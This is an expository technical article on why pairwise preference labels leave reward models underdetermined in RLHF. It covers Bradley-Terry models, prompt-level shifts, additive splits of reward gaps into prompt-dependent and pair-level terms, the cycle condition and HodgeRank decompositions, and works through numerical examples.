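# Why pairwise preferences do not determine how a reward splits into prompt-dependent and pair-level parts

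## Reward models trained on comparisons, and what the comparisons determine

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, the reward, which is supposed to be higher for better responses. The prompt is the text a user gives a language model, such as a question or an instruction, and the response is the text the language model writes back. A language model can write many responses to the same prompt, and developers use the reward to steer it towards the better ones.

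The usual procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, breaks it into three steps: train a language model that can follow users' questions, collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, then optimise the language model so that its responses earn high rewards. The reward model is used because nobody knows how to write a formula for qualities such as tact or helpfulness. People also find it hard to score answers directly. As Zhao (2026) notes in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a rater may be unable to say whether a response deserves 7.3 or 8.1 but still be confident about which of two responses is more accurate.

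Preference data consist of comparisons. An annotator, usually a person and sometimes another AI system, reads a prompt x and two responses, a and b, and picks the better response. This choice is the preference label. The reward model has to score each response individually, although its training data contain no scores.

### From labels to scores

The Bradley-Terry model connects labels to scores. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, trace it to Zermelo in 1929, who wrote of "playing strengths", and to a later formal treatment by Bradley and Terry in 1952. Each competitor has a positive strength, and i beats j with probability p_i / (p_i + p_j). A player of strength 3 beats a player of strength 1 three times in four. Reward modelling treats responses as the players and uses the logarithm of strength as the reward r, which can then be any real number.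 The probability that an annotator prefers a to b under prompt x becomes

P(a over b | x) = sigmoid(r(x,a) − r(x,b)), where sigmoid(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

We call the difference inside the brackets the total gap, D(x,a,b). When the gap is 0, the annotator is equally likely to prefer either response. The annotator prefers a 73% of the time when the gap is 1, and 95% of the time when it is 3. Solving the formula for D gives D = log(P / (1 − P)), the log-odds that the annotator prefers a. Odds of three to one therefore correspond to a gap of log 3, or about 1.1.

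*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) gives one derivation of the sigmoid. It assumes that every response has a true utility, and that each annotator adds a personal bias to each utility and picks the response with the higher total. An annotator then picks a exactly when their bias for b minus their bias for a is less than D. If this difference in biases follows a standard logistic distribution across annotators, the share who pick a is sigmoid(D). On this reading, D describes how a population of annotators divides over two responses. The paper adds that the same formula follows from randomness in the comparison itself, even if annotators agree on the scores.

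Training looks for the reward function that makes the observed labels most probable. For one label, with chosen response y_c and rejected response y_r, the loss is

loss = −log sigmoid(r(x,y_c) − r(x,y_r)).

The loss is 0.31 if the chosen response scores 1 higher than the rejected one, 0.69 if the scores are equal, and 1.31 if the chosen response scores 1 lower. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so raising the chosen score lowers the loss exactly as much as lowering the rejected score by the same amount. Raising both scores by the same amount leaves the loss unchanged.

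With many labels, minimising the average loss gives the gap D a definite value. If a fraction p of annotators would choose a over b, the average loss on that pair is −p log sigmoid(D) − (1 − p) log(1 − sigmoid(D)), which is smallest when sigmoid(D) = p. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proves more generally that the expected loss equals a constant plus a weighted average, over the pairs in the data, of the mismatch between true and predicted preference probabilities. If some reward function reproduces the true probabilities, then so does any reward function that minimises the expected loss, for essentially every pair that annotators compare.

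### Identified and observationally equivalent

*The Identification Zoo* (Lewbel, 2018) explains identification in econometrics by starting with what unlimited data of a given kind would reveal. For pairwise comparisons, this is the preference probability for every prompt and pair that annotators compare. A quantity is identified if those probabilities and the model allow it only one value. Two reward functions are observationally equivalent if they imply the same probabilities, so no dataset of this kind can distinguish them.

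If a stopwatch starts when the first runner finishes and stops when the second runner finishes, it measures the gap between them but not either runner's time.

The example also shows that the difference between two quantities can be identified even when the quantities themselves are not. Dufour and Hsiao (2008), in *identification*, state the general condition that a function of the parameters is identifiable if it takes the same value in all observationally equivalent structures. Lewbel stresses that identification comes before estimation. If a quantity is not identified, no estimator can be relied on to converge to it, and collecting more labels of the same kind will not help.

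### Adding a constant to every reward under one prompt

The best-known ambiguity in reward models concerns their zero point. Take any reward function r and any function f of the prompt alone, and define r'(x,y) = r(x,y) + f(x). For two responses to the same prompt,

r'(x,a) − r'(x,b) = r(x,a) + f(x) − r(x,b) − f(x) = r(x,a) − r(x,b).

The gap doesn't depend on f, so neither do the probability and the loss. This proves the result, which Zhao states as a formal proposition. We call f(x) the prompt-level shift.

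Suppose prompt x1 is a request to explain to a five-year-old why the sky is blue, and x2 is a request to explain it to a physics student. Response a is a single plain sentence, and response b is a paragraph on the scattering of light. The second reward function in the table adds 10 to every reward under x1 and subtracts 5 from every reward under x2.

| Reward function | Prompt | Reward of a | Reward of b | Total gap D | Chance that a wins |
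|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r | x1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 73% |
| r | x2 | 0 | 3 | −3 | 5% |
| r' | x1 | 12 | 11 | 1 | 73% |
| r' | x2 | −5 | −2 | −3 | 5% |

Under r, the two prompts have the same average reward, 1.5. Under r', the averages are 11.5 and −3.5. Both reward functions fit every possible set of within-prompt labels equally well, so the labels cannot determine whether these responses serve the child and the student equally well or serve one better than the other.

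This ambiguity is mostly harmless when training a language model. Picking the best of several responses to one prompt depends only on their order. The standard RLHF objective, which rewards high scores and penalises drift from a reference model, is also unaffected. Zhao derives its ideal solution, in which each response gets a probability proportional to its probability under the reference model times e^(r/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. Adding f(x) multiplies all of these weights by the same factor, which cancels when the probabilities are scaled to sum to one. The ambiguity matters when someone interprets the level of a reward, for instance by comparing scores across prompts.

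Statisticians usually remove the ambiguity by convention. Fang and colleagues list two common choices, making the scores sum to zero or setting one competitor's score to zero. *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs* (2026) measures estimation error in a way that accounts for the free constant. These conventions make scores comparable between two fits, but they add no information about which prompt has the better responses. Labels of another kind, such as absolute ratings, could add that information.

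### Chains of comparisons

Whether the prompt-level shift is the only freedom left depends on which responses are compared. Suppose annotators compare a with b and b with c under one prompt, and the two reward gaps are 1 and 0.5. Then the gap between a and c must be 1.5, so under the model a would beat c 82% of the time, although nobody has compared them. The same addition works along a chain of any length.

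Conversely, because the sigmoid is strictly increasing, two reward functions that imply the same probability for a compared pair must give that pair the same reward gap. The difference between the two functions is therefore the same at both responses. Each further comparison in a chain extends this equality to another response. If chains connect all the responses to a prompt, observationally equivalent reward functions can differ under that prompt only by a single constant, f(x).

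If the comparisons fall into separate groups, each group's rewards have their own free additive constant. For example, if annotators compare a with b and c with d, but never compare a or b with c or d, then adding 100 to the rewards of both c and d changes no prediction about the data. Yet it can turn c from a worse response than a into a far better one. Bong and Rinaldo (2021), in *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE*, state that no amount of data will resolve the ranking of two items in different groups.

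Real preference data are often close to the disconnected case. Sun and colleagues contrast the model's use in reward modelling with its use in a public arena that ranked 130 language models. Arena users supplied more than 1.7 million comparisons, and each language model took part in over 26,000 on average. In reward modelling, annotators typically compare each response with one other, once, so N responses yield about N/2 comparisons, mostly isolated pairs. Some datasets are better connected. According to Lambert, labellers for InstructGPT ranked 4 to 9 responses to each prompt, which links all the responses to that prompt.

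Identification also assumes that the probabilities are known, and a single label is a very poor estimate of a probability. If every response had its own free score, the best fit to one isolated label would be an infinite gap between the two scores, since the loss keeps falling as the gap grows. Fang and colleagues cite a condition from Ford (1957) that rules this out. It requires that, however the responses are divided into two groups, each group has at least one win over the other, so isolated pairs with one label each always fail it.

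In practice, a reward model uses one network with shared parameters to score all responses, rather than fitting a separate score to each, so a label on one pair affects the predictions for others. *Error Bounds for Statistical Estimators in BTL Model* (2026) shows, with an example of four alternatives in two separate groups, that this sharing can restore identification even when the comparison graph is disconnected. However, this identification depends on the assumed form of the reward function, and a different form could extend the same labels differently.

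Sharing does not generally recover f(x) either. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) shows that when a reward is a weighted sum of features, two sets of weights give the same choice probabilities exactly when they give the same weighted sum for every difference in features between compared responses. A feature of the prompt alone, such as its length, is the same for both responses, so its difference is always zero and the comparisons do not constrain its weight. A large network that reads the prompt can presumably represent many such features.

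### What sets the unit

The zero point of the reward is free, but its unit is fixed once the scale of the noise in the annotators' judgements is fixed. If that scale is s, then P = sigmoid(D/s), and a gap of 1 with s = 1 gives the same probability as a gap of 3 with s = 3. If s were free, the comparisons would identify only the ratio D/s. *The Missing Coefficients* makes the same observation for reward weights and a "choice temperature", where multiplying both by the same positive number leaves every choice probability unchanged.

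The Bradley-Terry model used for reward training fixes s at 1. Tripling all the rewards would then change the model's predictions. For a pair with a gap of 1, the predicted probability that the higher-reward response is preferred would rise from 73% to 95%, and enough labels would show which prediction is right. D is then measured in log-odds.

Using one unit everywhere is a strong assumption, because it requires the noise to be equally large for every prompt. In the sky example, the gap under the physics prompt is −3. If annotators were twice as erratic on physics as on children's questions, the underlying difference in quality would be −6 on the scale of the other prompt, but the labels would look the same. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) starts from the related problem that a binary choice shows the direction of a preference but not its strength. Strength has to be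 inferred from how often labels agree or from how the network generalises between comparisons. The paper adds further signals, such as how quickly an annotator answered.

All of this assumes that the Bradley-Terry model is correct. Preferences that run in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors, fit no set of scores. Pukdee and colleagues show that training on such preferences converges to the closest probabilities that scores can produce. In a synthetic test with 131,072 comparisons, the average error in the predicted probabilities was 2.8 percentage points when the data fit the model and 6.6 when they did not.

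Suppose, though, that the model holds, that chains of comparisons link the responses under every prompt, and that labels are unlimited. Then the total gap D(x,a,b) is known exactly. Several methods write this gap as a sum of two terms, one that may change with the prompt and one that depends only on the two responses. The prompt-level shift doesn't affect this step, because it has already cancelled out of D. A precedent in statistics suggests that knowing D may not be enough to determine the two terms. Fang and colleagues observe that attributes which stay constant across all comparisons can be absorbed into the competitors' scores. A tennis player's height, for example, is the same in every match, so without some further constraint the results cannot separate the effect of height from the rest of the player's merit.

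## Splitting a reward gap in two, and building other splits that fit equally well

A reward model can predict its training labels well while making little use of the prompt, because preference datasets rarely contain the same two responses under two different prompts. For example, a network that has learned to score longer responses higher can lower its loss on many pairs whatever the prompts ask for. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, looked for this problem in the reward model QRM-Llama3-8B. They took pairs of responses from two of its training datasets, replaced each pair's prompt with other prompts from the dataset, and recomputed the reward gaps. The new gaps were still centred on the original values.

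This matters because the better response often depends on the request. Someone who wants a one-line answer and someone who wants a full derivation may rank the same two responses in opposite orders. If the reward gap hardly changes between the two requests, the reward model ranks the responses wrongly for one of them. Mao and colleagues therefore set out to measure how much of a reward comes from the response alone, and to use that measurement during training.

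### The additive split

They write the reward as a sum of two components:

r(x,y) = r1(x,y) + r2(y).

The component r1 may depend on both the prompt and the response, while r2 gives a response the same score under every prompt. Subtracting the reward of b from the reward of a gives the total gap the same form:

D(x,a,b) = u(x,a,b) + v(a,b),

where u(x,a,b) = r1(x,a) − r1(x,b) and v(a,b) = r2(a) − r2(b). Here u is the prompt-dependent term and v is the pair-level term. Mao and colleagues call them the prompt-related and prompt-free reward gaps. Like D, both terms change sign when a and b swap places.

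On their conference poster, Mao and colleagues explain v as the model's preference when the prompt is unknown, and u as the extra preference information that a specific prompt supplies. v therefore looks like a measure of bias. For example, if v strongly favours the longer response across many pairs, the reward model appears to have a length bias.

Any reward function satisfies D = u + v, because we can always set u = D and v = 0. No set of preference labels could therefore show that the additive form is wrong. Mao and colleagues name this form as their main limitation for a different reason, that the real influences on a reward may not combine additively.

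They test a reward that is the product of two factors. The first is the response's length divided by the average length. The second is 1.0 for the response that suits the prompt better and 0.1 for the other. Suppose a is twice the average length and b is average. When a suits the prompt better, the gap is 2.0 − 0.1 = 1.9. It would be 0.9 if both responses had average length, so the extra length adds 1.0. When b suits the prompt better, the gap is 0.2 − 1.0 = −0.8 instead of −0.9, so the extra length adds only 0.1. No single number v(a,b) equals the effect of length in both cases, but there are still infinitely many ways to split the total gap additively.

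### Any offset gives another split

Take any split of D and any number c(a,b) that does not depend on the prompt. Add it to one term and subtract it from the other:

u'(x,a,b) = u(x,a,b) + c(a,b)

v'(a,b) = v(a,b) − c(a,b)

The new terms, u + c and v − c, still sum to the total gap D. The pair-level term v − c is still the same under every prompt because neither v nor c depends on x, and the prompt-dependent term u + c can still vary with the prompt. The only other requirement is that c(b,a) = −c(a,b), so that the new terms also change sign when the responses swap places. We call c the offset.

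The probability that an annotator prefers a is sigmoid(D), which the offset leaves unchanged. If the labels are independent, the likelihood of a dataset is a product of such probabilities, one for each label. The two splits therefore have the same likelihood on the training data, held-out data, and any future comparisons.

The converse also holds: any two splits of the same D differ by an offset of this kind. Suppose that u + v = D and u' + v' = D for a pair under every prompt of interest. Subtracting the first equation from the second and rearranging gives

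u'(x,a,b) − u(x,a,b) = v(a,b) − v'(a,b).

The right-hand side does not depend on the prompt, so neither does the left-hand side. Both sides therefore equal some c(a,b) that depends only on a and b, which gives u' = u + c and v' = v − c. Swapping the responses changes the sign of all four terms, so it also changes the sign of c.

Each pair of responses therefore has one free number. Four responses form six pairs, which gives six free numbers if v can take any value for each pair. Fewer are free if v has to come from scores for single responses, because the offsets must then sum to zero around every closed loop of responses.

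Mao and colleagues' first set of conditions on the two terms allows an extreme offset, with u at plus infinity and v at minus infinity everywhere, so they add a requirement to exclude it. The same problem arises with a large finite offset. For example, adding 100 to u and subtracting 100 from v for one pair leaves the predicted preferences unchanged, but u alone now implies that a almost always wins, and v alone implies that b almost always wins. Small offsets are harder to notice because the resulting terms are of ordinary size.

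### Counting equations and unknowns

Consider one pair of responses under K prompts, and suppose that the labels determine all K total gaps. The split has to satisfy

D1 = u1 + v, D2 = u2 + v, …, DK = uK + v.

These are K equations in K + 1 unknowns, the K values of u and the single value of v. Each new prompt adds one equation and one unknown, the value of u under that prompt, so there is always one more unknown than there are equations. This difference of one matches the one free offset.

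Assuming that all K gaps are known is generous, because most pairs in a preference dataset appear under a single prompt, so annotators have supplied information about only one gap for each. A trained network will output a gap for the same pair under any other prompt, but it extrapolates that gap from other pairs. Replacing prompts, as Mao and colleagues do, therefore gives the network's gaps under many prompts but not the annotators' gaps. Even a complete list of the network's gaps does not determine the offset.

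### One pair under three prompts

Alternative splits are easy to build:

1. Write down the total gap for the pair under each prompt. If only the preference probabilities are available, convert them to log-odds first.
2. Choose any number for v.
3. Subtract v from each total gap to get u.
4. If the responses appear in the opposite order, reverse the signs of all the terms.

Suppose response a explains how vaccines work in four paragraphs, and response b does so in two sentences. Prompt x1 asks for a detailed explanation, x2 asks how vaccines work, and x3 asks for a quick summary. The total gaps are 3, 1 and −1, so annotators prefer the long response with probabilities 0.953, 0.731 and 0.269. Here are three of the possible splits.

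| Chosen v | u under x1 (detail) | u under x2 (plain question) | u under x3 (summary) | What the split suggests about bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 1 | −1 | There is no bias towards either response, and the prompts account for every preference. |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | −2 | There is a moderate bias towards the long response. The plain question adds nothing to it. |
| 3 | 0 | −2 | −4 | There is a strong bias towards the long response, which the plain question and the request for a summary both reduce. |

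In every row, adding v to the three values of u gives 3, 1 and −1, so the preference probabilities are the same. But the rows imply different things about whether the reward model favours long responses. If v is the preference without a prompt, the long response would win 50%, 73% or 95% of the time, depending on the row. The split v = −1, u = (4, 2, 0) fits equally well and even suggests a bias towards the short response, which the plain question and the request for detail both outweigh.

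The middle row gives the plain question no effect. Choosing that row requires assuming that the plain question is neutral between long and short answers. The assumption may be reasonable, but it doesn't come from the labels. An analyst who instead treated the request for detail as neutral would get v = 3 from the same data.

### What all the splits have in common

The difference in u between two prompts is the same in every row of the table. Going from the request for detail to the plain question lowers u by 2, and going on to the request for a summary lowers it by another 2. The general proof takes one line:

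u(x1,a,b) − u(x2,a,b) = D(x1,a,b) − D(x2,a,b),

because v(a,b) appears in both gaps and cancels. The labels therefore do show how much a change of prompt shifts the preference between two responses. In the example, replacing the request for detail with the request for a summary divides the odds in favour of the long response by e^4, or about 55.

For one pair, an offset c changes any weighted sum w1·u1 + … + wK·uK + z·v by c(w1 + … + wK − z). The sum therefore stays the same under every offset exactly when z equals w1 + … + wK. The total gap u1 + v and the difference u1 − u2 meet this condition, but v alone and u1 alone do not.

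More generally, a quantity is the same in every split exactly when it can be calculated from the total gaps. All splits have the same total gaps, so anything calculated from them is also the same. Conversely, if a quantity is the same in every split, we can calculate it from the split with v = 0, where u is D. The spread of u across prompts is the same in every split, since adding a constant to a list of numbers does not change their spread. The share of the gap due to the prompt can change between splits, and so can a ranking of pairs by their v, because each pair can have a different offset.

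Mao and colleagues also measured differences between prompts when they replaced the prompts of QRM-Llama3-8B. Their finding that the gaps stayed near their original values does not depend on any split. It is good evidence that the choice of prompt often had a limited effect on the gap for those pairs, but it does not give a value for v. Suppose a pair had a gap of exactly 3 under every prompt. Both v = 3 with u = 0 everywhere and v = 0 with u = 3 everywhere would satisfy the equations. Most people would choose the first, but preferring it requires a convention, such as a rule that u must average zero over prompts.

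A reward model can score a response highest under its original prompt and still neglect the prompt when comparing two responses. One test in *Poolwise* (2026) scored a single response under its original prompt and under other prompts. When the alternatives were three related tasks, the original prompt produced the highest score in 94 to 97% of cases. But if the original prompt raises the rewards of both responses by 8, each response scores far higher under that prompt while the gap between them stays the same.

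A control in *Poolwise*, which repeats the test with a fixed reply in place of the real response, helps connect the two findings. With the fixed reply, the original prompt won 19 to 21% of the time against random alternatives, which is chance level. Against the related tasks, it won at chance level for five models and somewhat more often for two others, at 43% and 47%. Since the original prompt usually wins with the real response and much less often with the fixed reply, the reward gap between the two must often change with the prompt. So the prompt has a clear effect when only one response was written for it. The pairs that Mao and colleagues studied are a harder case because both responses answer the same original prompt.

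Whether the ambiguity in the split does any harm depends on the use. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, group together all the reward functions that would produce the same data. The ambiguity is harmless for a given use of the learned reward if every function in a group leads to the same result. The same reasoning applies to splits. Picking the best of several responses to a prompt uses only the total gaps, so offsets don't affect it. But an offset would change a reported length bias of v = 3. Mao and colleagues also use v to decide which comparisons to train on first, and a different offset for each pair could change that choice.

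### The full family of reward functions

The offset theorem concerns gaps, but a reward model outputs a score for each response. The corresponding result for the components r1 and r2 has two free functions:

r1'(x,y) = r1(x,y) + f(x) + g(y)

r2'(y) = r2(y) − g(y)

The function f is the prompt-level shift from the previous section. The function g is a response-level shift, which adds an amount to one component of a response's reward and subtracts the same amount from the other.

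Adding the two lines gives r' = r + f(x), because g cancels. A prompt-level shift changes no preference, so all members of the family predict the same preferences.

To show that the family is complete, suppose that r1' and r2' predict the same preferences as r1 and r2, and that chains of comparisons connect the responses under each prompt. As the previous section showed, the two total rewards can then differ only by a constant for each prompt, so

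r1'(x,y) + r2'(y) = r1(x,y) + r2(y) + f(x).

Define g(y) = r2(y) − r2'(y), which depends only on the response. Then r2' = r2 − g, and substituting this into the equation gives r1' = r1 + f + g. Every alternative therefore has the stated form.

This connects to the earlier result through c(a,b) = g(a) − g(b). In the vaccine example, r2 starts at 0 for both responses. Setting g(a) = −1 and g(b) = 0 raises r2 to 1 for the long response and leaves it at 0 for the short one, which gives v = 1 and the middle row of the table.

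With K prompts and M responses, r1 has KM values and r2 has M values. Connected comparisons determine M − 1 independent gaps under each prompt, or K(M − 1) in total. This leaves K + M free numbers, one for each value of f and one for each value of g. For example, three prompts and two responses give eight unknown scores, three known gaps and five free numbers. Only one of the five, the difference g(a) − g(b), affects the split of the gap. The other four are the three prompt-level shifts and a constant added to g for both responses.

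The split is less constrained if the comparisons under some prompt fall into separate groups. If the network's actual scores r(x,y) are given, as they are when someone tries to divide a finished reward model's output into components, f must be zero. But g is still completely free, so full access to the scores does not determine the split.

The shift f arises because the data are comparisons. Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from an agent's behaviour, has a close parallel. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) explains that behaviour determines the reward only up to a function of the agent's state, and that every equivalent reward differs in this way. The shift g arises because the reward is written as two components. Absolute ratings could settle f but would still leave g free, because g cancels when the two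 components are added.

Trained models can differ noticeably from human raters in their prompt levels. *Poolwise* divides 356 prompts from HelpSteer2, a dataset with human ratings, at the median prompt length. All 17 released reward models gave lower average rewards to responses in the longer-prompt half, by 0.02 to 0.39 standard deviations. Human helpfulness ratings for the two halves differed by only 0.05, with an uncertainty range that included zero. These averages do not isolate f, because the responses account for part of the effect. Substantial score differences between the halves remained when the same responses appeared under one generic prompt.

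### Why more training does not settle the split

Suppose a developer builds a network with separate outputs for u and v and trains it on preference labels. The loss depends on the two outputs only through their sum. Mao and colleagues note that an ordinary training step therefore ensures that the sum increases, but not that either term does. Raising u for a pair under every prompt and lowering v by the same amount leaves the loss unchanged.

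Statisticians measure how much a label reveals about the parameters with Fisher information, which describes how sharply the likelihood curves around the true values. If one label has preference probability p, its information about u and v is p(1 − p) multiplied by the matrix

| | u | v |
|---|---|---|
| u | 1 | 1 |
| v | 1 | 1 |

Raising u and lowering v by the same amount corresponds to the vector (1, −1), and multiplying the matrix by this vector gives zero. Information grows in proportion to the number of labels, so in this direction it stays zero even with a million labels. With K prompts, the flat direction raises all K values of u and lowers v by the same amount, and the same calculation applies.

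*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) obtains a similar result for a different pair of influences. In that model, the log-odds of a choice are the true reward difference multiplied by the annotator's attention, plus a default tendency to choose one of the responses. Labels identify only these log-odds, so a 50–50 vote may come from two equally good responses or from a large difference that annotators failed to notice. Xing concludes that neither a Bayesian prior, nor a larger neural reward model, nor more labels of the same kind can by itself recover the true reward.

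The same reasoning holds for u and v. More labels give a more accurate D, and a larger network can represent more complicated gaps, along with all the alternative splits. A better optimiser reaches the minimum loss more reliably, but every split of the best-fitting D has that same loss.

Other reward models with several internal parts have related problems. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) considers rewards that combine several objectives. With two objectives, comparisons can leave the order of the objectives undetermined, while with three or more there are infinitely many equivalent versions. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) gives each response a mean reward and a standard deviation, and proves that preference data alone do not determine these two functions.

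Training nevertheless ends with particular values of u and v, so something must have selected them. As Zhao observes about neural networks that can fit their training data in many ways, regularisation and optimisation select among the solutions. Regularisation usually means a penalty on large parameter values. In the vaccine example, treat u1, u2, u3 and v as four adjustable numbers and add a very small penalty on the sum of their squares. Among all the splits that fit, this penalty selects the one with the smallest value of

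(3 − v)² + (1 − v)² + (−1 − v)² + v².

The minimum is at v = 3/4, which gives u = (2.25, 0.25, −1.75). Making the penalty on v ten times the penalty on each u gives v = 3/13, or about 0.23. Penalizing only u gives v = 1, and penalizing only v gives v = 0. All four settings predict the same preferences once the penalty is small enough.

Adding prompts can make such an answer look better supported than it is. With 300 prompts, a hundred at each of the three gaps, the equal penalty gives v = 300/301, and more prompts bring v closer to 1. This convergence depends on the assumption, built into the penalty, that values of u should be near 0. If the penalty pulled them towards 1 instead, the same data would give v = 0 for any number of prompts.

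Gradient descent selects one split even without a penalty. If all four numbers have the same learning rate, each training step changes v by as much as it changes u1, u2 and u3 combined. The quantity v − (u1 + u2 + u3) therefore keeps its starting value throughout training, if the steps are small enough for training to converge smoothly. Starting all four numbers at zero leads to v = 0.75 again, while starting v at 2 and the others at zero leads to v = 1.25. If all four start at zero but v has a learning rate ten times as high as the others, v ends at about 0.97. If its learning rate is ten times as low, v ends at about 0.23. A real network shares parameters between its outputs and has no such simple formula, but its loss doesn't determine the split either. Repeating the training with the same settings may well give a similar v each time, but this agreement would reflect the settings rather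 than the labels.

A more restrictive model can remove the flat direction, but only by assuming how the gap splits. Suppose the developer requires u to be a weight times the amount of detail the prompt requests, coded as 1 for x1, 0 for x2 and −1 for x3. The only solution is a weight of 2 and v = 1. If the developer instead codes the same feature as 2, 1 and 0, the weight is still 2 and the three predicted preferences are the same, but v is now −1, so a bias towards the long response has become an equally large bias towards the short one.

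## When a term for a pair comes from scores for single responses

An offset c(a,b) can take any value for each pair, provided that it changes sign when the responses swap places. But if a developer wants two reward functions that each score one response at a time, the offset must be a difference between two response-level shifts, c(a,b) = g(a) − g(b), as the previous section showed. With any other offset, u and v still add up to the total gap, but they no longer come from scores for single responses. Someone who wants to remove a bias from a reward before training a language model on it needs an amount to subtract from each response's score, and a pair-level term gives only an amount for each pair.

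### The cycle condition

This example adds a third response, d, to the two earlier vaccine explanations. Response a has four paragraphs, b has two sentences, and d is a single phrase. The table gives two possible sets of pair-level terms, in order around the loop from a to b to d and back to a.

| v(a,b) | v(b,d) | v(d,a) | Sum around the loop | Scores that give these terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
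| 1 | 2 | −3 | 0 | a = 3, b = 2, d = 0 |
| 1 | 2 | −1 | 2 | None |

In the second row, v(a,b) and v(b,d) together require a to score 3 more than d, but v(d,a) requires a to score only 1 more, so no scores fit all three terms. All three still favour the longer response, so pair terms can fail to fit scores even when they agree on a ranking.

Responses can be drawn as points, with a line joining two points if their pair has a term. A loop is a route along these lines that ends where it began. Pair terms are differences of single-response scores exactly when the terms along every loop sum to zero, which is called the cycle condition.

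One direction is a short calculation. If v(a,b) = g(a) − g(b) for every pair, the sum around the loop above is

[g(a) − g(b)] + [g(b) − g(d)] + [g(d) − g(a)] = 0.

The same cancellation happens in a loop of any length, because the route enters each response as often as it leaves it.

Conversely, if every loop sums to zero and the lines connect all the responses, we can construct the scores. We choose one response as a reference and give it a score of 0. We give every other response the sum of the terms along any route from it to the reference. All such routes have the same sum, because going out along one and back along another forms a loop. The terms change sign on the way back, so the loop's sum, which is zero, is the difference between the two route sums. For any pair a and b that has a term, one route from a to the reference goes first to b and then follows b's route, so g(a) = v(a,b)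 + g(b), and hence v(a,b) = g(a) − g(b). If the responses fall into separate groups, the argument applies to each group. As with rewards, the scores are unique up to one added constant per group.

Xing proves this result for the log-odds of human choices under a single prompt. Pukdee and colleagues give an equivalent condition, that the odds equal a ratio h(a)/h(b) of positive numbers. They also describe how to collect data that is guaranteed to meet this condition, by drawing the preferred response from one distribution and the rejected response independently from another. Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, compare the condition to a market without arbitrage. If no trader can profit by swapping goods in a circle, a single list of prices explains all the exchange rates.

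A reward model's total gaps always satisfy the cycle condition, because each gap is the difference between two scores under the same prompt. Since D = u + v, the sums of u and v around any loop must cancel. In the failing row of the table, v sums to 2 around the loop, so u must sum to −2 under every prompt. Mao and colleagues define the prompt-free reward as a score for a single response, but their algorithm calculates v one pair at a time, with a rule whose results need not satisfy the cycle condition.

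### How much freedom is left

Four responses form six pairs, so there are six free offsets if each pair can have its own. If the offsets are differences between four values of g, only three are free, because adding a constant to all four values leaves the differences unchanged. For example, the offsets for a, b and d against a fourth response e determine the other three, since c(a,b) = c(a,e) − c(b,e).

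| Responses, all compared with each other | Free pair-level offsets | Free response-level offsets | Independent loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| 9 | 36 | 8 | 28 |

Each independent loop removes one free number, because the condition relates the values of v for different pairs. For example, if v(a,b) = 1 and v(b,d) = 2, then v(a,d) must be 3. The condition doesn't determine v for any single pair, since g(a) − g(b) can still be any number.

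When every pair has a term, checking every loop of three responses (a triangle) is enough. When some pairs have no term, longer loops need checking too. Jiang and colleagues give an example in which every triangle is consistent but a loop of six responses is not. A simpler example is a square whose only pairs are a with b, b with d, d with e, and e with a. It has no triangles to check, but if the term on each side is 1 going around the loop, the terms sum to 4 rather than 0.

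### Training data often contain no loops

In many preference datasets, the cycle condition rules out nothing. Mao and colleagues note that different training examples typically contain distinct pairs of responses. If each response occurs in only one pair, there are no loops, and any offset c for a pair can come from

g(a) = c/2 and g(b) = −c/2.

A developer could choose offsets that make r2 favour the longer response in every odd-numbered pair and the shorter one in every even-numbered pair. Both components would still be reward functions that score one response at a time, and they would predict the same labels as before. Showing the same pair under more prompts doesn't help, because v has only one value for that pair. A real network might not represent such an arbitrary r2 well, but that limit would come from the network, not the labels.

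The offset also doesn't have to be split into equal halves. Setting g(a) = c and g(b) = 0 gives the same v for this pair but changes how r2 ranks a against responses from other pairs. Without loops or links between pairs, those rankings are as arbitrary as the offsets.

Requiring single-response scores reduces the number of free offsets when a dataset ranks several responses to one prompt. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper, reports up to 36 comparisons per prompt, the number of pairs among nine responses. With nine responses, the requirement reduces the free offsets from 36 to 8. Loops can also run across prompts, since v is the same under all of them, but only if at least two responses appear under more than one prompt.

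Even a full ranking provides little evidence about whether human log-odds satisfy the cycle condition. If one annotator ranks nine responses, the 36 pairwise labels can never form a cycle. Estimating the log-odds for each pair requires many judgements of that pair.

### Dividing log-odds into scores and a cyclic remainder

Human log-odds can fail the cycle condition even if every annotator is consistent. Suppose a third of annotators rank three responses a, b, d, another third rank them b, d, a, and the rest rank them d, a, b. Then two thirds prefer a to b, two thirds prefer b to d, and two thirds prefer d to a. Each log-odds is log 2, or about 0.69, so the sum around the cycle is about 2.08. This is the Condorcet paradox from voting theory.

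No reward model that scores single responses can represent these preferences. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) instead trains a preference model that takes both responses as input and outputs the probability that a person prefers one to the other. This model can represent any pattern of pair preferences, including circular ones.

Jiang and colleagues show how to measure the part of the log-odds that scores cannot represent. Their method, often called HodgeRank, looks for scores s whose differences come as close as possible to the observed log-odds. It minimises the sum over pairs of

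w(a,b) × [D(a,b) − (s(a) − s(b))]²,

where the weight w(a,b) is usually the number of times annotators compared the pair. The differences between the fitted scores form one part of the log-odds, and whatever remains is the cyclic part. For each response, the weighted remainders against all its opponents sum to zero, so the cyclic part favours no response overall. The weighted squares of the two parts also add up to the weighted squares of the original log-odds, which makes it possible to say what share of the total is cyclic.

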